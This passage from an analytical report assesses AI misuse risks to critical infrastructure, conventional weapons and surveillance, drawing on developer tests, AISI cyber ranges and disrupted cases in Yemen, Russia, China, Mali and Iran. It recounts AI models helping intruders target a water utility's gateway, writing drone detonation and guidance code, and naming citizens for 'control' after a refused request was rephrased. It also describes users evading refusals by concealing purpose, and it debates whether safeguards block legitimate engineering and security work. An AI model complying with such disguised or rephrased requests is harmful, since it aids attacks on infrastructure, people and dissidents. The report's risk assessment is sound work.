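An attack on the office network alone can still be serious. A hospital that loses access to its patient records may have to cancel surgeries, even if the attackers never reach its medical equipment. But contaminating a city's water or wrecking a turbine generally requires control of the equipment itself. A reported "attack on critical infrastructure" could therefore be anything from the theft of customer records to the destruction of a plant, and most of the evidence about AI so far concerns the less severe attacks.

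### What OpenAI's cyber tiers measure

OpenAI's legal framework covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, "including on critical systems," and sorts models into three tiers. A Tier 1 model either gives no more help than public resources do or gives some technical help with attacks that use known methods. Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's two hacking thresholds, High and Critical.

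Only the description of Tier 3 mentions critical systems, and it does not name power, water or any other sector. OpenAI's tests of Astra give a better idea of what the company looks for. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It had only preliminary test results and expert opinions at the time, but it applied the higher standard anyway, as it had with earlier models when it could not rule out that they had crossed a threshold.

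By September 1, OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

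These results matter for infrastructure because power and water companies also use browsers and operating systems. But OpenAI's announcement describes no test on an industrial controller, and a model could excel at breaking into browsers without being able to identify which changes would damage a pump. The Critical rating is therefore strong evidence that Astra could help someone get into an operator's computers, but much weaker evidence that it could help them damage the equipment.

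Astra's Critical rating also doesn't mean that it can break into every system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, describes tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than its predecessor on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but it didn't solve most of the medium and hard ones and solved none at the highest level.

### How OpenAI released a Critical model

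OpenAI released Astra to the public but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give more defenders access through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

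These protections apply whatever the target is, so someone attacking a power company should get the same refusals as someone attacking a bank. They also interrupt legitimate security work, which could include a utility checking its own systems for flaws. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Anthropic has added protections of this kind even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the generally available Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity and biology tasks.

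### Simulated attacks on a control system

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simulated cyberattacks, including one on the kind of control system used in power stations. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses, and measures how far a model can get through an attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones," imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Another, "Cooling Tower," is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the model starts with access to the network.

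In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says this does not necessarily mean the model is weak with industrial systems, because it got stuck on the parts of the range that involved ordinary computers.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the same model was the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. The improvement on both ranges suggests that better general hacking can also enable a model to complete an attack on a control system, at least when the industrial part is short.

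Both ranges are easier to attack than a real plant because they have no staff or security software to stop an intruder, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI is adding such defenders to its ranges. On the other hand, AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and it expects models would do better with a higher limit.

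The May result came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. No later post on AISI's blog, up to late October, has a title about control systems. Developers sometimes include outside testers' findings in their system cards, so an auditor should look there for newer results.

### Attacks on real operators

Dragos' *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) describes an early case in which an unidentified intruder used commercial AI models to find and target a control system. Dragos, a security company, was helping to investigate a larger series of break-ins at Mexican government organizations between December 2025 and February 2026. The intruder had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the technical work.

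One victim was the water utility in Monterrey. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the intruder was looking for data to steal until it emerged that the office network was connected to industrial equipment. Claude identified the gateway to that equipment as a valuable target and, when instructed to attack it, tried to get in. The attempt failed because the utility had managed its passwords well. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything beyond the gateway.

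Claude therefore helped the intruder attack the office network but did not affect the water supply. However, it recognized the important machine and explained why it mattered, which the intruder might not have been able to do alone. Its training to refuse harmful requests did not prevent this. Anthropic has since strengthened its safeguards, so the same request might fail today.

The security company Kaspersky counted roughly forty attacks on industrial organizations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary crimes such as ransomware, and only a few reached machinery. Some of these cases were more destructive than anything yet linked to AI. They are listed below with Monterrey and the FBI's warning of December 2026.

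| Case | Reported role of AI | How far the attackers got | Reported effect on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Wrote software and identified the industrial gateway | Office network | None |
| Israeli food producer | None | Refrigeration controls | Compressors destroyed |
| Malware aimed at Israeli water plants | None | Malware deletes itself before it acts | None |
| Controllers at US water, energy and government sites | None | Controllers and operators' screens | False data on screens |
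| Campaigns in the FBI's warning | Automated several stages | Computer networks and data | None described |

Engineers at the Israeli food producer spent most of a week rebuilding the refrigeration system. The company that handled the response attributed the attack to a group directed by the Iranian state. The attackers knew enough about refrigeration to choose settings that would destroy the compressors.

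The people who wrote the water malware apparently lacked that kind of knowledge. The security company Darktrace judged that, if activated, the malware could have done real damage by raising chlorine levels and water pressure. But a programming error made it delete itself, and the part meant to cause the damage was unfinished. This is evidence that someone wanted to sabotage water plants, but not that they could.

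Help Net Security concludes that such attacks have been rare more because attackers lack engineering knowledge than because they lack access. There have been too few incidents to prove this, and attackers may also hold back because they fear retaliation. Still, access does seem to be easier. The group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran attacked US controllers without needing to discover a software flaw, because the equipment was exposed to the internet. Between September and November 2025, the networking company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, whereas all the attempts to change that data came from a single machine.

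If lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, AI could reduce it by explaining how a plant works to someone who has never worked in one. Monterrey is a small example. Nobody has yet confirmed a case in which a model supplied the knowledge for an attack that damaged equipment.

### The FBI's warning and other official statements

On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers were using AI to automate several stages of their intrusions, from studying the target to removing its data. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) dates the campaigns to at least October and describes targets in "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement." "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, a usage required by an executive order.

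The warning is good evidence that AI-assisted intrusions are already a problem for these organizations, but not that AI has disrupted power or water supplies. The FBI counts government offices and police forces as critical infrastructure, and the warning signs it lists involve login systems, cloud accounts and web applications rather than industrial controllers. The organizations targeted were also not necessarily breached.

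Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not specify which US agencies were targeted or who was responsible. Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, some at infrastructure organizations. This confirms that such attacks are affecting infrastructure operators, but not that anyone reached their equipment.

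The FBI says AI-assisted attackers can quickly combine several minor security mistakes to take control of a network. It advises organizations to automatically cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected machines, because these attacks move much faster than human intruders do. The danger it describes comes mainly from speed, and a model can be fast without being able to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

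In August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. CBS News mentions hospitals among the institutions at risk. These companies know their unreleased models well, but their letter is a forecast, so it is weaker evidence of what attackers have already done than an incident report would be.

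### Models below the threshold

The Monterrey intruder did not need a model rated High or Critical. One of the models used was GPT-4.1, and OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High for hacking in February 2026, around the time the break-ins ended. An auditor who checked only the thresholds would have found that nothing had triggered them.

Open-weight models make this problem worse. AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the best of them matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests.

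Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that was about to become open-weight. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading US models. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can run it repeatedly. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

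Some of these models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Claude attempt, although repetition won't help if the model always fails at the same step.

If the gap of four to seven months held, an open-weight model with the skills to complete Cooling Tower would appear between about September and December 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because open-weight developers may be unable to reproduce Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. The estimate still suggests that infrastructure operators should not count on developers' safeguards for long.

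### Whether a general cyber safeguard is enough

Developers have good reasons to treat attacks on infrastructure as a form of hacking. Someone who attacks a power station from another country has to break into its computers, so a model that refuses to help with the break-in also prevents the damage. The Cooling Tower results also suggest that general hacking tests give some warning of what models can do to control systems. A general safeguard against hacking also protects every sector, including those developers didn't think to list.

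The argument is weaker for someone who already has access. An angry employee at a chemical plant doesn't need to hack anything and might only need to learn which mistakes the equipment can't withstand. Maintenance engineers ask the same questions to avoid those mistakes. A cyber classifier would have little reason to flag these questions. The same applies to an outsider who uses one company's model to break in and asks another company's model about the machinery.

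OpenAI's tests for violent planning might catch an employee who mentions wanting to hurt people, but they would be less likely to catch one who only asks how a boiler fails. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks has a threshold for that kind of help. A cyber safeguard also would not address an attack on a substation with explosives or a drone.

A classifier for dangerous engineering questions could easily do more harm than good, because so many people need the answers to keep industrial plants safe. Testing models would be easier to justify. An equivalent of OpenAI's laboratory-troubleshooting tests for biology would measure how much a model helps people with no industrial experience understand how a simulated plant could fail. OpenAI's published cyber tests measure the ability to find and exploit software flaws, an ability that the attackers who reached US controllers did not need.

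## Conventional weapons and explosives

Safeguards against hacking give infrastructure some protection, but building a rocket or a bomb doesn't require hacking. For conventional weapons, developers have relied mainly on bans, trained refusals and account monitoring. Anthropic went further in 2026, after it found customers in three countries using Claude for weapons work.

Conventional weapons raise the separate problems of weapons programs, which take a team of engineers and a lot of software, and of shootings or homemade bombs, which may take one person and a few questions to an AI model.

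### What a model can and can't contribute

A guided weapon needs software to steer it, and few engineers can write that software well. Weapons programs also require a lot of paperwork, including technical specifications, proposals for official approval, reports on foreign weapons and requests for quotes from suppliers. Language models are good at writing both the software and the paperwork.

A model can't provide explosives, metal or electronics, or manufacture anything. A team can learn how a rocket behaves in flight only by firing one. Models therefore help most when a group already has the hardware but lacks programmers. They may also make materials easier to get by helping a buyer find suppliers.

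### The six cases Anthropic disrupted

Evidence about secret weapons programs has usually come from governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators, who study recovered hardware and public sources. An AI developer can sometimes see the work while engineers are still doing it. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

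| Case | Who was behind it, in Anthropic's assessment | What Claude contributed | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket and missiles, Yemen | A group in the north of the country | Guidance and control software | A test firing that apparently failed |
| Drone swarm, Russia | A small team, probably freelance | Coordination, targeting and detonation software | Simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
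| Anti-torpedo system, China | Someone associated with a defense manufacturer | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and some control software | Many drafts of the proposal |
| Electronic warfare, China | A military-industrial researcher | About 16 software modules for jamming radar and choosing targets | Twelve versions of the software |
| Procurement, Russia | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Supplier research, tender documents and emails | At least one order described as shipped |
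| Intelligence on microwave weapons, China | A defense intelligence writer with a team of three | Research and briefings | A 23-page report for leaders |

The anti-torpedo case shows how useful a model can be even when it only helps with paperwork. The user wanted a Chinese defense manufacturer to approve the system, so Claude reviewed each draft of the proposal in the role of a hostile expert, and the user revised the text in response. A team would normally have to wait for colleagues to read 200 pages before getting this kind of feedback.

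The researcher working on electronic warfare built software that ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts in the order to suppress them. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The software also connected to another model that the researcher ran on an internal network, which Anthropic's ban could not affect.

The Russian procurement manager wrote to superiors that the purpose was to get around European trade controls. The emails to suppliers were vaguer about the customer. Anthropic notes that weapons procurement is especially hard to detect because requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches look mundane individually.

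Anthropic is the main source for all of this. Press coverage such as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) relies on the company's account. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how common such work is.

### The rocket group in Yemen

The group worked in territory controlled by the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). Anthropic describes the group only as a "cell" in northern Yemen, and its location doesn't prove that the Houthis ran it.

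The group's members had three programs: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which maneuvers at more than five times the speed of sound. Only the rocket is known to have been tested, so the other two programs are better evidence of the group's aims than of its ability to build such weapons.

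The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of software engineers. Its members ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude wrote and adjusted the software that steers and stabilizes a flying vehicle, and ran flight simulations. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the members concealed the software's purpose, and other requests got through.

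Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. The failed test suggests that AI-written guidance software did not make up for whatever else the group lacked. But within hours the members asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. A model can't carry out a field test, but it can help a team learn from one, so the need for field testing may be a weaker barrier than it first appears.

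Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies. The group lost Claude's programming help, but it had already used that help to build simulation tools that run offline without Claude. Anthropic had a limited view of the wider program, so nobody outside the program can say how much time Claude saved.

### The drone-swarm team in Russia

The Russian team did both civilian and military work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to it, and the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. Its members had ties to a regional university and claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology programs. Anthropic could not verify the funding and concluded that the team was not a state body.

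In mid-May 2026 the team began building software for a swarm of drones that explode on impact. Claude wrote code that let the drones share information, steer toward a target by camera and trigger the explosive. In the team's design, a small language model on board would decide whether a drone should attack, observe or return. It could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval.

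The team left little doubt about its purpose, since it trained its target-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted detections into "enemy" and "friendly," and used a point in Ukraine's Donetsk region for its demonstration strike.

The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not describe a flight, so this project seems to have made less progress than the Yemeni rocket. The bans stopped further help but did not remove the code, which Claude Code had saved directly in the team's own files. The team could try to finish the project with another model.

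### Anthropic's simulated drone tests

On the day it published the six cases, the company also released Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which tests how well models can write this kind of software on their own. (It also tests how well they can locate people, a matter of surveillance.)

In the main test, a model writes software to fly a simulated four-rotor drone into a vehicle a few hundred meters away. After each launch, the model receives the result, the flight record and the drone's camera footage, and can change its code before the next launch. Each model gets 12 launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings, for a total of 540 launches. Starting positions vary so that the model can't memorize one scenario. Every launch counts toward the score, which rewards a model that finds a working approach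 quickly.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle, easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Vehicle in a color that blends in | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

All the models are Anthropic's except the open-weight Kimi K3. No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it. Opus 5's overall score of 20% is therefore a poor guide to its performance in any single setting. In 60 launches per setting, it hit the parked vehicle about 48 times and the moving one about 28 times, together roughly 70% of all its hits.

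The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models was much smaller in a second test, in which the drone dropped objects on a target. Anthropic counted a flight as successful if the typical miss was under five meters. Against a stationary target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights and Opus 5 on nearly all. Against a slowly moving target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 53% and Opus 5 on 76%. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% and no other model exceeded 7%.

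In a third test, models had to navigate a drone along a route while someone interfered with its GPS signal. Kimi K3 flew well with a clean signal but ended more than 100 meters off course under every kind of interference. Opus 5 did better when the signal simply dropped out, finishing within five meters of its destination on about a third of flights. No model succeeded in the hardest setting.

These numbers come from a simulation, which limits how much they can show about real drones. Simple graphics make a vehicle easier to recognize in some respects and harder in others. Some real drones use a separate device to keep track of a target, which would remove the difficulty that caused most models to fail in the hard settings. A real drone can also fail in ways that a simulation leaves out, as seems to have happened with the Yemeni group's rocket.

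Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound, because the models worked without internet access, ready-made software or a human partner. That is reasonable for what a person and a model could build together, but the argument is weaker for uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people could do without AI. If a group can download good guidance software, a model that writes its own adds less. The tests also had no comparison group of people working without AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly.

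### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Someone planning a shooting or a bombing does not need flight software, and the known cases involve much simpler questions. Police or prosecutors, rather than AI developers, have usually made these cases public.

On January 1, 2025, a US soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

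Four months later, a man killed himself and injured four others by bombing a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but did not name the program. The man charged with shooting two people dead at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to chat logs made public in the case.

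These cases show that attackers consult chatbots, but not that the attacks would have failed without them, since people built bombs and chose crowded places long before language models existed. The right baseline is an ordinary web search, and nobody has published a careful comparison for any of the three cases. A chatbot could still help a beginner by answering follow-up questions that a search engine would leave them to work out alone.

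The killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 led to the clearest change in a developer's practice. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the killer's account, and the company banned it in June 2025 for violent content. OpenAI didn't alert the police then because it decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan, as its rules required. After the killings, it told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for referring users to the police and would set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. It said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

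Losing a Claude account is a setback for a weapons program that depends on it to write code, but matters very little to a person who already owns a gun. Developers can do more about such a person by recognizing the danger and telling someone who can intervene. OpenAI's "safety context" safeguard, which looks across conversations, helps it recognize the danger. Looser criteria for reporting, however, will send the police to more people who were only venting or writing fiction.

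Trained refusals remain the first defense, and they don't always improve from one model to the next. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas, without its production safeguards. The model responded safely to 94.7% of them, compared with 96.3% for Opus 5, and requests about targeted violence accounted for part of the decline. Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.5% with the standing instructions from Anthropic's own app. In longer conversations without those instructions, it also did worse than Mythos 5 on violent extremism.

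### What developers ban and what they block

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to produce, modify, design or illegally acquire weapons and explosives, or to get around regulations in order to obtain them, according to the text in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. The ban on getting around regulations covers the Russian procurement manager, who wasn't designing anything. Anthropic added high-yield explosives by name in 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, though the older wording already covered explosives in general.

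Anthropic started blocking requests automatically in other areas before conventional weapons. In May 2025 it introduced "Constitutional Classifiers," which check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that in August it was also working with the US government's nuclear experts on a tool to distinguish questions about reactors from questions about bombs.

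Anthropic launched its classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development in 2026. On September 10, it described them as "recently launched", without giving an exact date, and said it had built them after finding misuse of Claude in this area. An Anthropic guide to Fable 5, which the company released in June, lists three subjects on which a classifier can refuse a request: hacking, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The list omits weapons, which suggests that the new classifiers came later, though it would also omit classifiers that only flag conversations for review.

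It is also unclear which models have the new weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with classifiers that can decline a request, but a model can have a biology classifier and no weapons classifier. Anthropic's (2026) summaries of its September and October models describe automated filters for chemical and biological weapons but do not mention any for conventional weapons. Anthropic has given no figures for how many weapons requests the new classifiers catch or how many harmless ones they block, so an auditor can record that they exist but not how well they work.

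Anthropic now has a capability test for conventional weapons, which the earlier sections' checklist requires for a full "yes" on testing. But the system card for Fable 5.1, dated nine days before the drone results, has no section on conventional weapons. Anthropic tested several models that were already in use, and its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't make a release depend on the test's outcome.

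OpenAI also bans weapons development, but its two-stage monitor and its safeguards for violence could both miss an engineer writing missile software. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit instructions for building weapons. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibit weapons development, but Meta can do little to enforce them because the models are open-weight.

### Ordinary engineering and lawful military work

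Most of what Claude did in the six cases was ordinary work. Software that keeps a rocket stable has much in common with software for a drone that surveys crops, and a tender document for magnetometers resembles other tender documents. A classifier that blocked all such work would obstruct aerospace students, hobbyists and many companies. Anthropic concedes that its classifiers will be imperfect for this reason, but argues that it is better to start with imperfect ones and improve them.

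The drone tests support the objection more than Anthropic acknowledges. Opus 5 beat the Mythos models largely through good engineering habits. It made smaller changes between launches, rewriting about 9% of its code each time, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. It also tested ideas in its own small simulation before using a launch. Developers want every coding model to work this way, and they probably can't train a model to be worse at building weapons without also weakening its general engineering ability.

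But a safeguard can judge code in context. The Russian team wrote a target category for people and a command to detonate, and the Chinese researcher entered a list of bases in Taiwan. Crop-surveying software wouldn't include any of these. A classifier that looked for such details, followed by an investigator who read the rest of the account, could have caught both projects without affecting most drone engineers. The procurement case is harder because the incriminating evidence was in the manager's briefings, not in the purchases.

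The other part of the objection is that weapons work is often legal, and AI developers themselves sell to armies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic banned a Chinese engineer who used Claude to draft an anti-torpedo proposal for the Chinese navy, for breaching its rules against weapons work and against using Claude from an unsupported region. The engineer was probably breaking no Chinese law, and the system would defend ships. Calling this misuse reflects a judgment about who should have the technology, one that many Americans would share and many Chinese people would not.

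A capability threshold can't separate authorized from unauthorized work on conventional weapons, because both require the same skill from the model. This is less of a problem for biological weapons, which nearly every country has agreed by treaty not to have. Safeguards for conventional weapons have to depend heavily on who the customer is, and several of the groups Anthropic caught had disguised their locations.

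Developers worry about some weapons even when the customer is lawful. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, partly because it considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human. The Russian swarm was meant to do that. The case for a safeguard is even simpler with the rocket group in Yemen, because a group that can't hire guidance engineers gains far more from a model than an established arms manufacturer does. A developer could also measure uplift to such groups before release without first deciding which armies it approves of.

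## Surveillance and locating individuals

Many people who criticize a government online leave enough traces for a skilled analyst to identify them. They post photographs, mention their neighborhood and reuse nicknames. Their main protection has been the time this analysis takes. A security service had enough analysts to read everything an opposition leader wrote, but not everything written by everyone who attended a protest.

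Personal data is often already free online, cheap to buy or in an intelligence agency's files, but searching it and connecting the pieces used to take too many people. Anthropic argues that language models remove much of the protection this gave. Cheaper analysis helps small groups that could never employ analysts, and governments that collected more data than they had time to read. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that a model, unlike a keyword search, can answer open-ended requests such as finding people who might fit a certain profile.

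### Linking accounts to one person

In the same study as its drone simulations, Anthropic tested how well models do this work. For the first test, it used a model to write WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook posts by invented people around protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. In each of 200 tasks, the model under test had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. It also had to sort people into targets, their close associates and bystanders. The scores penalized both false matches and missed ones.

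Claude Mythos Preview did best at both jobs. The open-weight Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the best models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, where the invented people took more care to hide.

A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates a person would need 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to read the material and produce its assessment. Anthropic did not have human analysts do the tasks, so the test shows that the model is much faster than a person but not whether it is more accurate.

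The invented posts were repetitive and sometimes sounded unnatural, so Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models rather than an estimate of how they would perform on real accounts. A model's mistakes don't necessarily protect anyone, since a security service may act on a doubtful match that a court would reject.

### Locating people from photographs and posts

In the second test, models had to say where people had taken 6,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without searching the internet or seeing the files' location data. In the third, they had to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of each person's posts, using a search tool. Anthropic defined a home as the center of the area where someone posted most often.

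| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs placed within 1 km | Posts: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

An error of 37 km is often small enough to identify a city but not a street. The share of photographs placed within a kilometer matters more to someone in hiding, and the models differ less on that measure. Opus 5's median error was almost five times Mythos Preview's, but it placed 18% of the photographs within a kilometer, compared with 23.7% for Mythos Preview.

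Anthropic compared the models with human players using published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from Google Street View. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. The tasks were similar but not identical. GeoGuessr players could look around and move through the scene, which should have helped them, but a Flickr photograph may be more likely than a random stretch of road to show a landmark. Anthropic had also removed images that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The comparison suggests that the best models are at least as good as expert players, but it can't establish how much better they might be.

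The Flickr photographs were public, so some of them might have been in the models' training data. Anthropic repeated the test with images from after the models' training cutoff and got similar results.

Using the Twitter posts, at least one of six models placed each of 135 people (8%) within a kilometer of home. Most of these people had named a street, a venue or a campus building. Another 17 had revealed their location only through clues such as dialect, local sports teams and transit lines. Anthropic attributed the remaining 23 mostly to luck. Excluding those 23, the models placed about one person in 15 within a kilometer of home.

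The posts date from 2010 and come from people who had shared their location, so they may have been less careful than a dissident would be. But Anthropic's rules probably lowered the scores, because a monitor blocked searches that copied a user's words. The models often tried to identify users, although the task was only to find where they lived. In one case, two models took a surname from a memorial post for the user's grandmother and searched genealogy records. They found the family's metropolitan area but missed the user's home by about 90 km.

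Like the drone tests, these three don't measure uplift directly. They also don't cover following someone's movements in real time.

### Mali's phone surveillance platform

One person in Mali used Claude to do the work of a software team and build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic believes this person was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and it can recognize a voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings.

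Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. Lakana 360 can write a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had it do so without asking for a warrant. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Mali's security services detain and abduct opposition figures and journalists, but Anthropic does not link any arrest to the platform.

Claude designed the software, but the platform analyzes the dossiers with other models that run on local computers. The consultant therefore needed Claude mainly for programming, which the account-linking and location tests don't measure.

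### Two Iranian units

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets, from which it chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. It also had Claude build a web interface for Arman, a central system in which each person's file has a tab marked "action" and lists their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

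The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude for its engineering work. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks.

### Which requests the models refused

Claude refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it agreed to many of their requests to build surveillance tools. It also helped with some requests from a Chinese operator who was trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale, but it helped profile people whom the operator might exploit because of debts or relatives still in Xinjiang. It also wrote messages to them in Syrian Arabic, which the operator did not speak.

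In October 2025, OpenAI described two users who asked ChatGPT to help plan surveillance tools but not to do the monitoring itself. One wanted project plans for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The other wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone used either system.

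Requests to build tools are harder to refuse because, as with weapons software, most of the work is ordinary. Phone companies and hospitals also need databases that match records to people. But the Mali project contained a clear warning sign, since few legitimate customers would want to produce intelligence dossiers without a warrant.

Refusals of openly abusive requests were not dependable either. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest. After the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control," which included coercive summonses and monitoring of their movements. In another Chinese case, Claude complied over many sessions. The pattern of difference between the two kinds of request comes from selected cases, so it can't be treated as a measurement.

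### What a ban can stop

Anthropic's ban ended the Malian consultant's access to Claude but did not switch off Lakana 360, which the end user had already deployed. The Qom unit had also finished its Firefox extension and started using it before Anthropic banned the accounts.

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier case in which users who were probably in China had ChatGPT debug a tool for finding calls for protests abroad. The users said the tool sent reports to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. Its code relied mostly on a small open-weight Llama model from Meta. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not see whether or where anyone ran the tool.

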